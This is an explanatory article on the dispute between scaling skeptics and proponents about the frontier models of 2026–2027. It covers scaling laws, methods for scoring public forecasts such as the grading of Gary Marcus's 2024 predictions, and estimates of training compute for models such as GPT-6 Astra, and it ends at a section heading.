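# Public predictions by scaling skeptics and proponents about the frontier models of 2026 and 2027

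## What scaling skeptics and proponents disagree about

Scaling means improving an AI model by making it larger and training it on more data with more computation. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have improved largely in this way since about 2020, when researchers at OpenAI found that a model's errors at predicting text shrink in a regular way as the model, its data and its computation grow. Companies have since announced data center investments totalling hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Scaling proponents, including the leaders of several companies that build frontier models (the most capable general models at a given time), expect further scaling to keep producing better models. Scaling skeptics expect it to fall short of what the companies promise, and some of them are developing other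 approaches.

The argument became heated in 2022. In March, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is now professor emeritus at New York University, published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Two months later Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at Google's laboratory DeepMind, declared that the game was over and that everything was now about scale. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, recalls that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was among those who mocked the essay. LeCun has since left Meta and started a company, AMI Labs, on the premise that scaling language models will not produce human-level AI. His two positions are compatible, because whether progress has hit a wall and whether scaling alone reaches human-level AI are separate questions, though people on both sides often treat them as one.

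### What goes into a frontier model

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) gives a standard rough estimate for pretraining, which is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) the model reads.

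Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program grades the attempts, and developers use the grades to adjust the model. Mathematics and programming suit RL because a computer can check the answers. Long attempts take a lot of computation and the model learns only a little from each one, so RL can use very large amounts of compute. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that, going by talk on Twitter, companies already used more compute for RL than for pretraining (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*).

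Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to reason when it answers, rather than during training. A model that can work through more steps can solve harder problems, and many developers now rely on this. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and the ability to work in many steps. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, calls it the harness. In April 2026 he told Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that progress is "no longer just about the model".

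The word "scaling" can refer to different kinds of spending. When Marcus wrote in 2025 that pure scaling had failed, he meant adding data and chips to training. He listed test-time compute as a new approach that companies had turned to because the old one was producing smaller gains. A company leader who says that scaling continues usually means both training and test-time compute.

### The scaling law

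A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's prediction error falls as compute, data and model size grow. Researchers measure the error as a loss: the less probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, the higher the loss. With C for training compute, the formula is

$$\text{loss} = \text{floor} + a \times C^{-b}$$

where a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) links it to the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that no model can remove because a writer could have continued the sentence in several ways. The part above the floor is the reducible loss.

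If b is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11 percent, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21 percent, and halving it takes about a million times the compute.

The value 0.05 is an illustration, close to the 0.054 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. Their formula for compute has no floor, however. Subtracting a floor from the same curve leaves a remainder that falls more steeply, so the reducible loss may well shrink faster than the illustration suggests. If b were 0.15, for example, ten times the compute would cut the reducible loss by 29 percent.

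Returns diminish whatever the value of b, because each further cut of the same percentage takes ten times as much added compute as the one before. Marcus told Leah Hoffmann, in *'Not on the Best Path'*, that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" for language models in 2022 and that the field had dismissed him by pointing to the scaling laws. Taken literally, the phrase describes those laws, so the dispute is over whether the returns are still worth having.

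On logarithmic axes, the reducible loss should fall along a straight line, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) recounts that it has done so over many orders of magnitude. Researchers are still working out why, and no theorem guarantees that the line continues. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model because the slope differs between training regimes. Kaplan and colleagues expected their own predictions to break down at some point far beyond the models they had trained, because the amount of data in their recipe grew too slowly to support the loss they predicted.

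Data remains the practical worry. Under the later formula in *Fast and Simplex*, the optimal number of training tokens grows roughly with the square root of compute, so a run with a hundred times the compute needs about ten times as much text, and good text is becoming scarce.

### Four claims

Four claims get mixed together in public debate:

- Claim A: more pretraining keeps lowering the loss as the scaling law predicts.
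- Claim B: the lower loss buys abilities worth its cost.
- Claim C: the whole package of pretraining, RL, test-time compute and scaffolding keeps improving models quickly.
- Claim D: scaling today's methods is enough for AGI or for reliable systems. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means an AI able to do most mental work as well as people.

Outsiders can seldom make the measurements needed to test Claim A. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman declined to give its size or architecture in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. A flattening loss curve does not refute the claim, because the formula predicts that loss will flatten as a model nears the floor.

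The formula doesn't help with the step from claim A to claim B. Marcus objected in 2022 that predicting the next word differs from comprehension, so a law about prediction doesn't guarantee understanding. There is early evidence that small gains in loss can still matter. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) tested models that had learned to generate images on recognizing objects. Accuracy kept improving smoothly with model size even after the loss had come so near its floor that the curve bent. That result covers one image task at the scale of 2020 and doesn't address cost, which has become the harder half of claim B. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, puts the typical capital cost of a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

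Claim C (models keep improving overall) can hold even if pretraining stalls, because a company can use its next chips for RL or longer reasoning. But C is much harder to extrapolate than A because it lacks a formula. Patel told Sutskever that he knew of no relationship for the newer methods as clean as the power law for pretraining.

People combine the claims in unexpected ways. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, was lukewarm about B but confident of something close to D. He argued in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that pretraining was reaching diminishing returns in 2025, but that transformers (the standard design of language models), scaled pretraining and reasoning are the only foundations AGI needs.

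### Who asserts and who denies what

Marcus mainly denies claim D, that scaling today's methods is enough. In May, he restated on X his 2022 argument that scaling pure language models would not lead to AGI and that developers would have to add symbolic tools (Marcus 2026). LeCun also denies D, saying "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*). Sutskever doubts that claim B, that lower loss brings abilities worth the cost, holds strongly enough for more scaling to transform models. He told Patel that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not change everything. Laboratory leaders mostly assert A to C, and some assert D.

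Brockman is the clearest example of a leader who asserts claim D. He told Kantrowitz that the debate about how far text models can go was over, and that they would reach AGI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is about halfway between Brockman and LeCun on this claim. Transformer reports that he thinks existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, and that there is a roughly even chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

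The skeptics also propose different remedies. Marcus wants neurosymbolic AI, systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. LeCun wants world models, learned models of how an environment changes, which a system can use to predict the results of its actions. Sutskever thinks current models generalize far worse than people and says he has ideas about the cause that he cannot discuss. Skeptics, like proponents, have money at stake. Sutskever's company has raised $3 billion and LeCun's more than $1 billion on the premise that the dominant approach is missing something.

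### Why progress on C leaves D open

If models keep improving quickly through 2027, claim C will have been right, but D could still be false, partly because C concerns the rate of improvement and D concerns where it ends up. A method can produce better results for years and still level off below the target. It can also raise average scores without removing the occasional failures that make a system unreliable. Sutskever described to Patel a model that does well on difficult tests but, in ordinary coding, introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

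The other difficulty is that the package in claim C already contains some of what skeptics asked for. Marcus argued in May that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a neurosymbolic hybrid because it uses code interpreters and a harness of ordinary software. He sees the success of such agents as confirming what he wrote in 2022.

Marcus's argument is a good one against the slogan of that time, "scale is all you need", but it is weaker as a position on the models of 2026 and 2027. Almost any frontier model can now run code, and if that is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, no future success could be evidence against his view. He would then be rejecting only pretraining without tools, which few proponents still defend as a route to AGI. Claim D counts scaffolding among today's methods, so denying it means naming something else that is missing. Marcus does this elsewhere, in *"Scale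 Is All You Need" is dead*, where he calls for world models and an understanding of causality as well as symbols.

Progress on C still bears on D because it can undercut the reasons skeptics give. Marcus told Hoffmann that neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly, citing a 1998 experiment in which small networks he had trained to copy even binary numbers failed on odd ones. Results far from the training data would count against that reason, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Marcus also argued in 2025 that test-time compute would help mainly in mathematics and coding, where companies can generate large amounts of checked data. Fast gains in work that is harder to check would weaken that argument.

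No company announcement can settle claim D. Brockman ended the Astra briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" and said he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI. But he left it to users to decide whether the model meets their definition, and he told Stratechery that the single moment everyone would recognize as AGI had never come.

### Why the models of 2026 and 2027 are a test

The frontier models of 2026 and 2027 are the first that companies train on clusters drawing about a gigawatt of power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that by November 2026 the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI also estimates that the record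 in August 2024 was 237 megawatts. Skeptics and proponents had both predicted what such an increase would or would not bring, so the resulting models could contradict either side's predictions.

A training run at a "gigawatt cluster" may use only some of the site's chips, because the site can split them among many jobs. OpenAI trained Astra, its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its site in Abilene, Texas. According to Epoch AI, Abilene had about half as much computing capacity in late May as it has now, so a model released at the start of September was probably trained with less than a full gigawatt. Larger runs should follow, which would make the models of 2027 a stricter test of scale. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke of 400,000 GPUs coming online for Astra's successor, as PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports.

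Successive models also differ in more than size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and large investments in pretraining, RL and alignment. Astra's results therefore bear directly on claim C (the whole package keeps improving) and only indirectly on claim B (lower loss from pretraining brings abilities worth its cost). Testing B separately would require comparing two models that differ only in pretraining.

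## Turning a public statement into a forecast that can be scored

Public predictions about AI are often too vague to score. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, noticed that people with confident opinions tend to avoid statements that an event could refute. They say that AI can never reason, or that it will be as smart as PhDs, but they don't name a game it will never win or an exam it will pass. Anyone scoring such a statement has to supply the missing details, and should do so before looking at the outcome, because knowing the outcome makes one reading seem like the only possible one.

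### The procedure

Begin with the speaker's own words and their date. Retellings drop qualifications, and the date shows what the speaker could already have known.

The next step is to decide which of claims A to D the statement bears on. "Scaling is over" could mean that extra pretraining no longer lowers the loss (A), that the lower loss isn't worth its price (B), that models as a whole have stopped improving quickly (C) or that today's methods will stop short of AGI (D). The same outcome can support the statement on one reading and refute it on another, so the scorer uses the reading that fits the speaker's surrounding argument, or scores two readings if both fit.

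Then write the resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether a forecast came true, by what date, and who judges. They have four parts:

- **Threshold.** This should be a number or a task that a third party can check. Carlini defined an "AI system" as anything that works without human input, including a language model that can search the internet and run programs. That settled in advance whether success with tools counts, which is what Marcus and his opponents argue about in the case of coding agents.
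- **Deadline.** It needs a date and an event. A company may announce a model in December and release it in April, so the criteria should state which of the two counts.
- **Judge.** The best judge is a published measurement or a person with no stake in the result. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, the creator of *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* found Marcus's grading of his own earlier forecasts "somewhat debatable" and chose to go by general consensus. Because that is a loose standard too, the creator promised not to bet.
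- **Conditions.** Sutskever's remark that a hundredfold increase in scale would not change everything applies only if the increase happens. If compute grows fivefold, the forecast is void, and nobody should count it as a hit or a miss.

Before checking the result, a scorer should record what the speaker's opponents expected, as a probability if possible. Prediction markets are useful for this because they keep a dated record of the odds. A forecast that both sides would have made can't show which side is right, however accurate it was.

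### Two calculations

The Brier score measures how good a stated probability was. It is the squared gap between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50 percent every time.

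Over many forecasts, the score rewards honest probabilities. If events of a certain kind happen 80 percent of the time, a forecaster who says 80 percent each time will average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. One who exaggerates to 95 percent will have a worse average of about 0.18, because each miss now scores 0.90 instead of 0.64.

The likelihood ratio measures how far an outcome should move a reader between two views. It is the probability one side gave the outcome divided by the probability the other side gave it, and the reader multiplies the odds between the views by this ratio. If skeptics gave an outcome 90 percent and proponents gave it 60 percent, the odds in the skeptics' favor are multiplied by 1.5 when it happens. A reader who started at even odds would then put the probability that the skeptics are right at 60 percent. If proponents had given the outcome only 10 percent, the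 odds would be multiplied by nine, and the same reader would end at 90 percent.

A failed forecast can be stronger evidence than a successful one. In the 90-against-60 case, the skeptics gave a 10 percent chance that the outcome wouldn't happen, and the proponents gave 40 percent. If it doesn't happen, the odds shift against the skeptics by a factor of four. So when both sides think an outcome is likely, the more confident side gains little if it happens and loses a lot if it doesn't.

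Likelihood ratios from several outcomes can be multiplied only if the outcomes are independent under each view. The outcomes of seven predictions about the same industry in the same year are not independent, because one surprise, such as a new training method, can make several of the predictions wrong.

### Marcus's seven predictions for 2024

On March 10, 2024, Marcus posted seven short predictions for the year on Twitter. Marcus (2025) reviewed them the following January in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* and judged that "all seven were pretty much right on the money", with a possible asterisk for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in December 2024 but not yet released. Outside the seven, he called himself "flat out wrong" for doubting that investors would give OpenAI another large funding round.

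Marcus later described the result as 7 out of 7 and asked Oliver Habryka, who runs a web forum where people discuss AI, for a critique. Habryka inverted each prediction, asked whether the original or the inverted version better matched what happened that year, and gave each prediction a score between 0 and 1. The pseudonymous blogger lhl, who already had a low opinion of Marcus's recent work, had separately graded the first four.

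| Prediction for 2024 | Marcus | Habryka | lhl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 GPT-4-level models | Right | 0.35 | 1 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | Right, with a possible asterisk | 0 | 0 |
| Price wars | Right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Very little moat for anyone | Right | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | Right | 1 | Not graded |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Right | 0 | Not graded |
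| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | Right | 0.1 | Not graded |
| Total | 7 of 7 | 3.25 of 7 | 2 of 4 |

Habryka added that a total of 4 would be reasonable and that 5 would be a stretch.

Habryka counted more than 20 models at GPT-4's level, from more than ten companies. He relied on Epoch AI's list of 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly GPT-4's scale. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports about two such models a month in 2024. The count is rough because Epoch AI inferred many of the compute figures from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI also thought o1-mini, which Habryka included, probably fell below the threshold. Even so, removing the doubtful cases probably wouldn't reduce the total to ten.

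Marcus may have meant developers, though, since he also said the profits would be split seven to ten ways. lhl named models from nine developers besides OpenAI and marked the prediction correct. Marcus complained that only about two such models existed when he wrote and that people were surprised by his number. A commenter replied that people in Habryka's circle had expected dozens since mid-2023, and that Marcus would have gotten credit for "7 or more".

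Habryka disputed Marcus's forecast of no massive advance by calling 2024 the year of reasoning models, which he considered the biggest advance since roughly the transformer. lhl likewise pointed to o3's benchmark results and to test-time compute. Marcus replied that his explicit test was whether GPT-5 appeared, that nearly everyone had expected it soon, and that he deserved credit for making a risky prediction.

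Several commenters took his side. One, robo, wrote that the magic of everything improving with scale seemed to have slowed after GPT-4. Another argued that a stronger base model makes every other technique work better but reasoning models do not, and suspected that OpenAI had released them to distract investors from a disappointing base model. The suspicion about investors was speculation, but the distinction between base models and reasoning models matters for scoring, because the prediction held up well if it was about larger pretraining (claim B) but failed if it was about models overall (claim C).

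A commenter offered a wording that would have avoided the problem: no system released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4, apparently through larger pretraining, as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The commenter thought this version was clearly correct but uncontroversial among people they knew.

The part about GPT-5 was more controversial, and the opponents' expectations are on record. In January 2024 a prediction market gave a 76 percent chance that GPT-5 would be released before January 2025. OpenAI did not release it until August 2025, so that forecast scores 0.58. If Marcus had put 90 percent on "no GPT-5 in 2024", he would have scored 0.01, and the likelihood ratio in his favor would have been 90 to 24, or 3.75. But he gave no probability, and under his wording he could have been right even if GPT-5 had come out and disappointed. The market's odds may also have shifted by March.

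Marcus's prediction of "modest lasting corporate adoption" could mean modest adoption that lasts, or adoption of which only a modest part lasts. Habryka took the first meaning and called the prediction extremely false, since companies everywhere were trying to put AI into their products. He conceded that Marcus had a better case under the second meaning, and that nobody could yet judge what would last. Marcus and two commenters objected that trying a tool is different from adopting it. Other participants cited surveys in which firms' use of AI grew by 38 to 78 percent a year, but a growth rate doesn't show how much adoption there was or whether it would last.

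Habryka's inversion also left out a case. He contrasted "modest" adoption with adoption that was either close to zero or among the fastest in American history. Adoption that was substantial but not among the fastest would also make the prediction false. The test works only when the inverted version covers everything the original excludes.

Habryka counted Nvidia when he scored Marcus's forecast about profits. Nvidia's profits exceeded the combined operating costs of OpenAI and Anthropic. Marcus objected that Habryka had invented his own definition, and a commenter who otherwise disputed Marcus's complaints agreed that Marcus plainly hadn't meant the companies selling the hardware. Without those companies, the forecast did much better, because the leading model developers were spending more than they earned.

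The remaining items were easier to score. Both graders thought competition had pushed prices down, though lhl gave half a point because the most capable models still cost nearly as much as GPT-4 had at launch. Nobody in the discussion contested the prediction about hallucinations.

Accepting Marcus's meaning on just two items, profits and GPT-5, would raise Habryka's total from 3.25 to 5.15 on the same facts about 2024. Neither total measures how well Marcus forecasts. The totals are also weak evidence about scaling, because price wars, moats and the division of profits are business questions. Only the predictions about a massive advance and hallucinations bear directly on what larger models can do.

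### Common failures

A forecast's threshold is vague if two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the forecast came true. Proponents set vague thresholds as readily as skeptics do. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted that AI developers would largely eliminate hallucinations. When Marcus offered a bet, Suleyman defined "largely eliminated" as a model that still errs 20 percent of the time, according to a post by Marcus that Nieman Lab quotes. Both men could have claimed to be right about the same model in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, marks his prediction as false on the ground that lines of code are the wrong measure, but a reader questioned that interpretation.

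A speaker can move a predicted date without admitting a miss. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", as Marcus recorded. If a speaker later names a new date, a scorer should keep the old forecast on the list, score it, and add the new one separately. If someone gives 80 percent every year to a breakthrough in the following year, and it comes in the fifth year, the average Brier score is 0.52, about twice as bad as always saying 50 percent. A reader who sees only the last forecast will credit the speaker with 0.04. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025) guards against this with dated predictions that he published in 2018 and promised to review every January until 2050.

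A correct forecast that nobody disputed can provide almost no evidence about which side is right. Marcus predicted with high confidence that copyright lawsuits over generative AI would continue throughout 2025. If he gave that a 99 percent probability and a typical laboratory leader would have given it 97 percent, the likelihood ratio is about 1.02. Checking whether anyone publicly expected the opposite helps identify such forecasts.

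Large tallies can hide this problem. davegoldblatt (2026), in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, extracted 2,218 claims from Marcus's newsletter and scored them with Claude and ChatGPT. Commenters on frontpage objected that no person had checked the verdicts, and davegoldblatt acknowledged that having a language model judge claims about language models is circular. One commenter also attributed Marcus's rising accuracy to his criticizing models only where most people agree. The tally doesn't test that explanation because it counts a claim everyone accepted as much as one that few believed.

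The choice of forecasts can bias the results in either direction. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the forecasts it evaluated for 2025 had overestimated AI, but noted that people who make striking near-term forecasts are more likely to expect striking progress. A fair sample therefore covers everything a speaker predicted over a period, including forgotten forecasts.

Self-grading is easy to recognize but hard to avoid, because few outsiders want to grade forecasts. It does less harm when the speaker fixed the numbers in advance, because anyone can repeat the grading. The team behind AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid progress, graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026), but it had stated many of them as figures that could prove wrong. An outside grader may have leanings too. The blogger Dan Luu began *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, a review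 of another prominent AI skeptic, by disclosing his own past positions. These included finding that futurists' predictions were generally wrong and arguing that people underestimated AI's effect on jobs.

Ranges that are too narrow are harder to detect, because any single miss might be bad luck. Carlini asked visitors to his website about 30 questions on the future of AI. Half called for a probability, and the rest for a range that the person was 90 percent sure would contain the answer. He promised to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 to show how their predictions had held up. If more than one in ten of the true answers fall outside the ranges, the ranges were too narrow.

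A few misses are weak evidence of poor judgment, because a well-calibrated forecaster who gives fifteen 90 percent ranges should expect one or two. If the questions were independent, that forecaster would have four or more misses only about 6 percent of the time, and five or more about 1 percent. But AI questions are seldom independent. A year of unexpectedly fast progress can push many answers past the top of their ranges at once, so a run of misses in one direction may come from a single wrong assumption about the speed of progress.

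Experts' ranges have sometimes held up well. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* finds that the 90 percent ranges of 352 experts whom Katja Grace surveyed in 2016 had failed only once, on the video game Angry Birds, though a later survey by Grace left the article's author less impressed. When a range proves right, its width also needs checking, because a range of "between 2020 and 2060" will seldom miss but gives readers almost no help in deciding whom to believe about 2027.

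## Checking whether the new models are larger and what the extra scale bought

Many forecasts about the models of 2026 and 2027 depend on companies training much larger models than before. Scoring such a forecast starts with checking whether the new models are in fact much larger. Companies seldom publish the numbers that would show this, so outsiders estimate them from chips, electricity and dates.

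### Estimating training compute

In Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, the group explains its two main methods. If a developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations directly. Otherwise it multiplies four quantities:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{seconds}$$

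Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or for data from other chips, so large training runs usually reach 30 to 50 percent. In Epoch AI's worked example, OpenAI trained an image model for about 2,500 chip-days in 2020. At a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second per chip and an assumed utilization of 30 percent, the run took about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

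The same method gives a figure for a gigawatt of computing power, using data from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) on SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee. By June 2026 the site had about 440,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and 946 megawatts to run them, or about 2.15 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server. Epoch AI puts the site's speed at 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or about 5 × 10¹⁵ per chip. Estimates for older models mostly count operations on 16-bit numbers, which these chips perform half as fast, so the comparable speed is 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per chip.

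One gigawatt at 2.15 kilowatts per chip runs about 465,000 chips. If they train a model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 35 percent utilization, the result is

$$465{,}000 \times (2.5 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.35 \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{27} \text{ FLOP}$$

Reasonable changes to the assumptions shift this estimate considerably. Epoch AI thinks the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 lasted between 90 and 165 days. Combining that range with utilization of 30 to 50 percent gives 2.7 × 10²⁷ to 8.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

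Switching to 8-bit numbers could make a model appear to have used twice the compute of its predecessor, even if the company used no more chips or training time. With 8-bit numbers, the same chips running for the same time perform up to 7 × 10²⁷ operations, and Epoch AI doesn't adjust its figures for precision.

Power figures need similar care. Epoch AI ranks data centers by the power available to their computing hardware, but a company may announce the power of the whole facility, which is typically 1.2 to 1.4 times as large because of cooling and other losses. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Its figures for a single site can also differ between pages. It lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in the ranking and 1,246 in its data documentation. The site's estimated capacity also rose between August and November, from 1.1 million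 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a common unit based on an earlier Nvidia chip. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI share the site, so its total capacity is an upper limit on any one run there.

### How the new runs compare with earlier ones

| Model or run | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, from hardware and duration |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, apparently from benchmark scores |
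| GPT-4.5, second estimate | 1.1–5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's ranges for chips and days, at 35 percent utilization |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Undisclosed; perhaps 7.6 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 Blackwell chips for 100 days, at 35 percent |
| One gigawatt for 100 days | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | The calculation above |

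Epoch AI's two estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute show how uncertain such figures are. Its list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, it estimates that the company used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, that compute would be roughly two to eight times the listed figure.

Estimates from benchmark scores are too rough to show whether the gap reflects something about GPT-4.5 itself. They give the compute a model with those scores would usually need, and when Epoch AI tested the method on models whose true compute it knew, the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the real figure. If the larger figure for GPT-4.5 is right, the model scored like one trained with a fraction of its compute, which is roughly what a skeptic of pretraining would expect.

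Epoch AI expects its "confident" compute estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the truth 90 percent of the time, its "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and its "speculative" ones within a factor of about 31. Its guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because outsiders pieced together its hardware and training time from secondhand reports. So a statement such as "this model used 30 times as much compute as GPT-4" has a wide margin of error for both models.

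OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that the company instead put its effort into post-training a smaller model. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The largest training runs kept growing over that period, but they didn't always produce the best models.

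No developer seems to have published the training compute of its 2026 flagship. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Outsiders have guessed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organizations in April, took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, but they based those guesses on the company's total chip supply, not on information about the run itself.

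GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. If they were Blackwell chips like those in Memphis, they would draw about 215 megawatts, and a hundred days of training would come to about 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 36 times the estimate for GPT-4 but only one and a half times the estimate for Grok 4. A longer run or more chips would raise the figure. OpenAI calls Astra its largest run so far, which bears out Epoch AI's September 2025 forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

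This is a smaller increase than the trend would suggest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If compute had grown at that rate from Grok 4 onward, a run in September 2026 would have used about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than four times the estimate for Astra. That estimate could easily be off by that much, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company kept up with the trend.

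No one has come close to the hundredfold increase that Sutskever discussed, so forecasts that depend on it remain untested. A full gigawatt for 100 days would be about seven times Grok 4, and a hundred times Grok 4 would need about 14 gigawatts for the same period.

The models of 2027 could be several times larger than Astra. If OpenAI used all 400,000 of the GPUs that Huang mentioned for a single 100-day run, and they were no faster than Blackwell chips, the run would take about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Growth beyond that will be harder. Epoch AI predicts, in posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, that no single site will have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks runs could stop getting longer around 2027. Developers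 could compensate by using more chips or by spreading a run over several sites.

### How much of the compute goes to pretraining

A total for training compute doesn't show the split between pretraining and RL, which matters for claim B (the lower loss from pretraining brings abilities worth its cost). Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on later training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made later training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques allowed a developer to cut pretraining compute about tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could match the result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training.

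Because companies were spending so little on RL, they could increase that spending very quickly at first. Epoch AI assumed that RL for OpenAI's early reasoning models, up to the version of o3 previewed in December 2024, took between 1 and 30 percent of the compute of the underlying model. It cites an estimate that RL compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL would catch up with pretraining in eight months if it started from 1 percent, and any further increase would then have to come out of the whole training budget. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that the rapid growth could last little more than another year.

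The split of Astra's compute between pretraining and RL is unknown. If half of the 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP went to RL, the pretraining run used about 4 × 10²⁶, which is within the range for GPT-4.5 and slightly below Grok 4's total. Astra would then hardly be a test of larger pretraining. OpenAI hasn't said whether the 100,000 GPUs were also used for RL. If they did only the pretraining, Astra's total compute was higher.

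It is even unclear which compute to count as part of a training run. A developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should then include the compute that trained the large one. Final runs are only part of a company's research spending. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. GPT-4.5's final run cost about $1.2 billion of that, using the high end of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and price. The rest paid for experiments and other models.

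Company spending is a poor substitute for estimates of individual training runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Those sums include the cost of answering users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a newer attempt to estimate how much compute each of five leading developers uses for research, training and inference (running finished models), but these company-wide estimates can't give the size of a single model.

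### Benchmarks and task length

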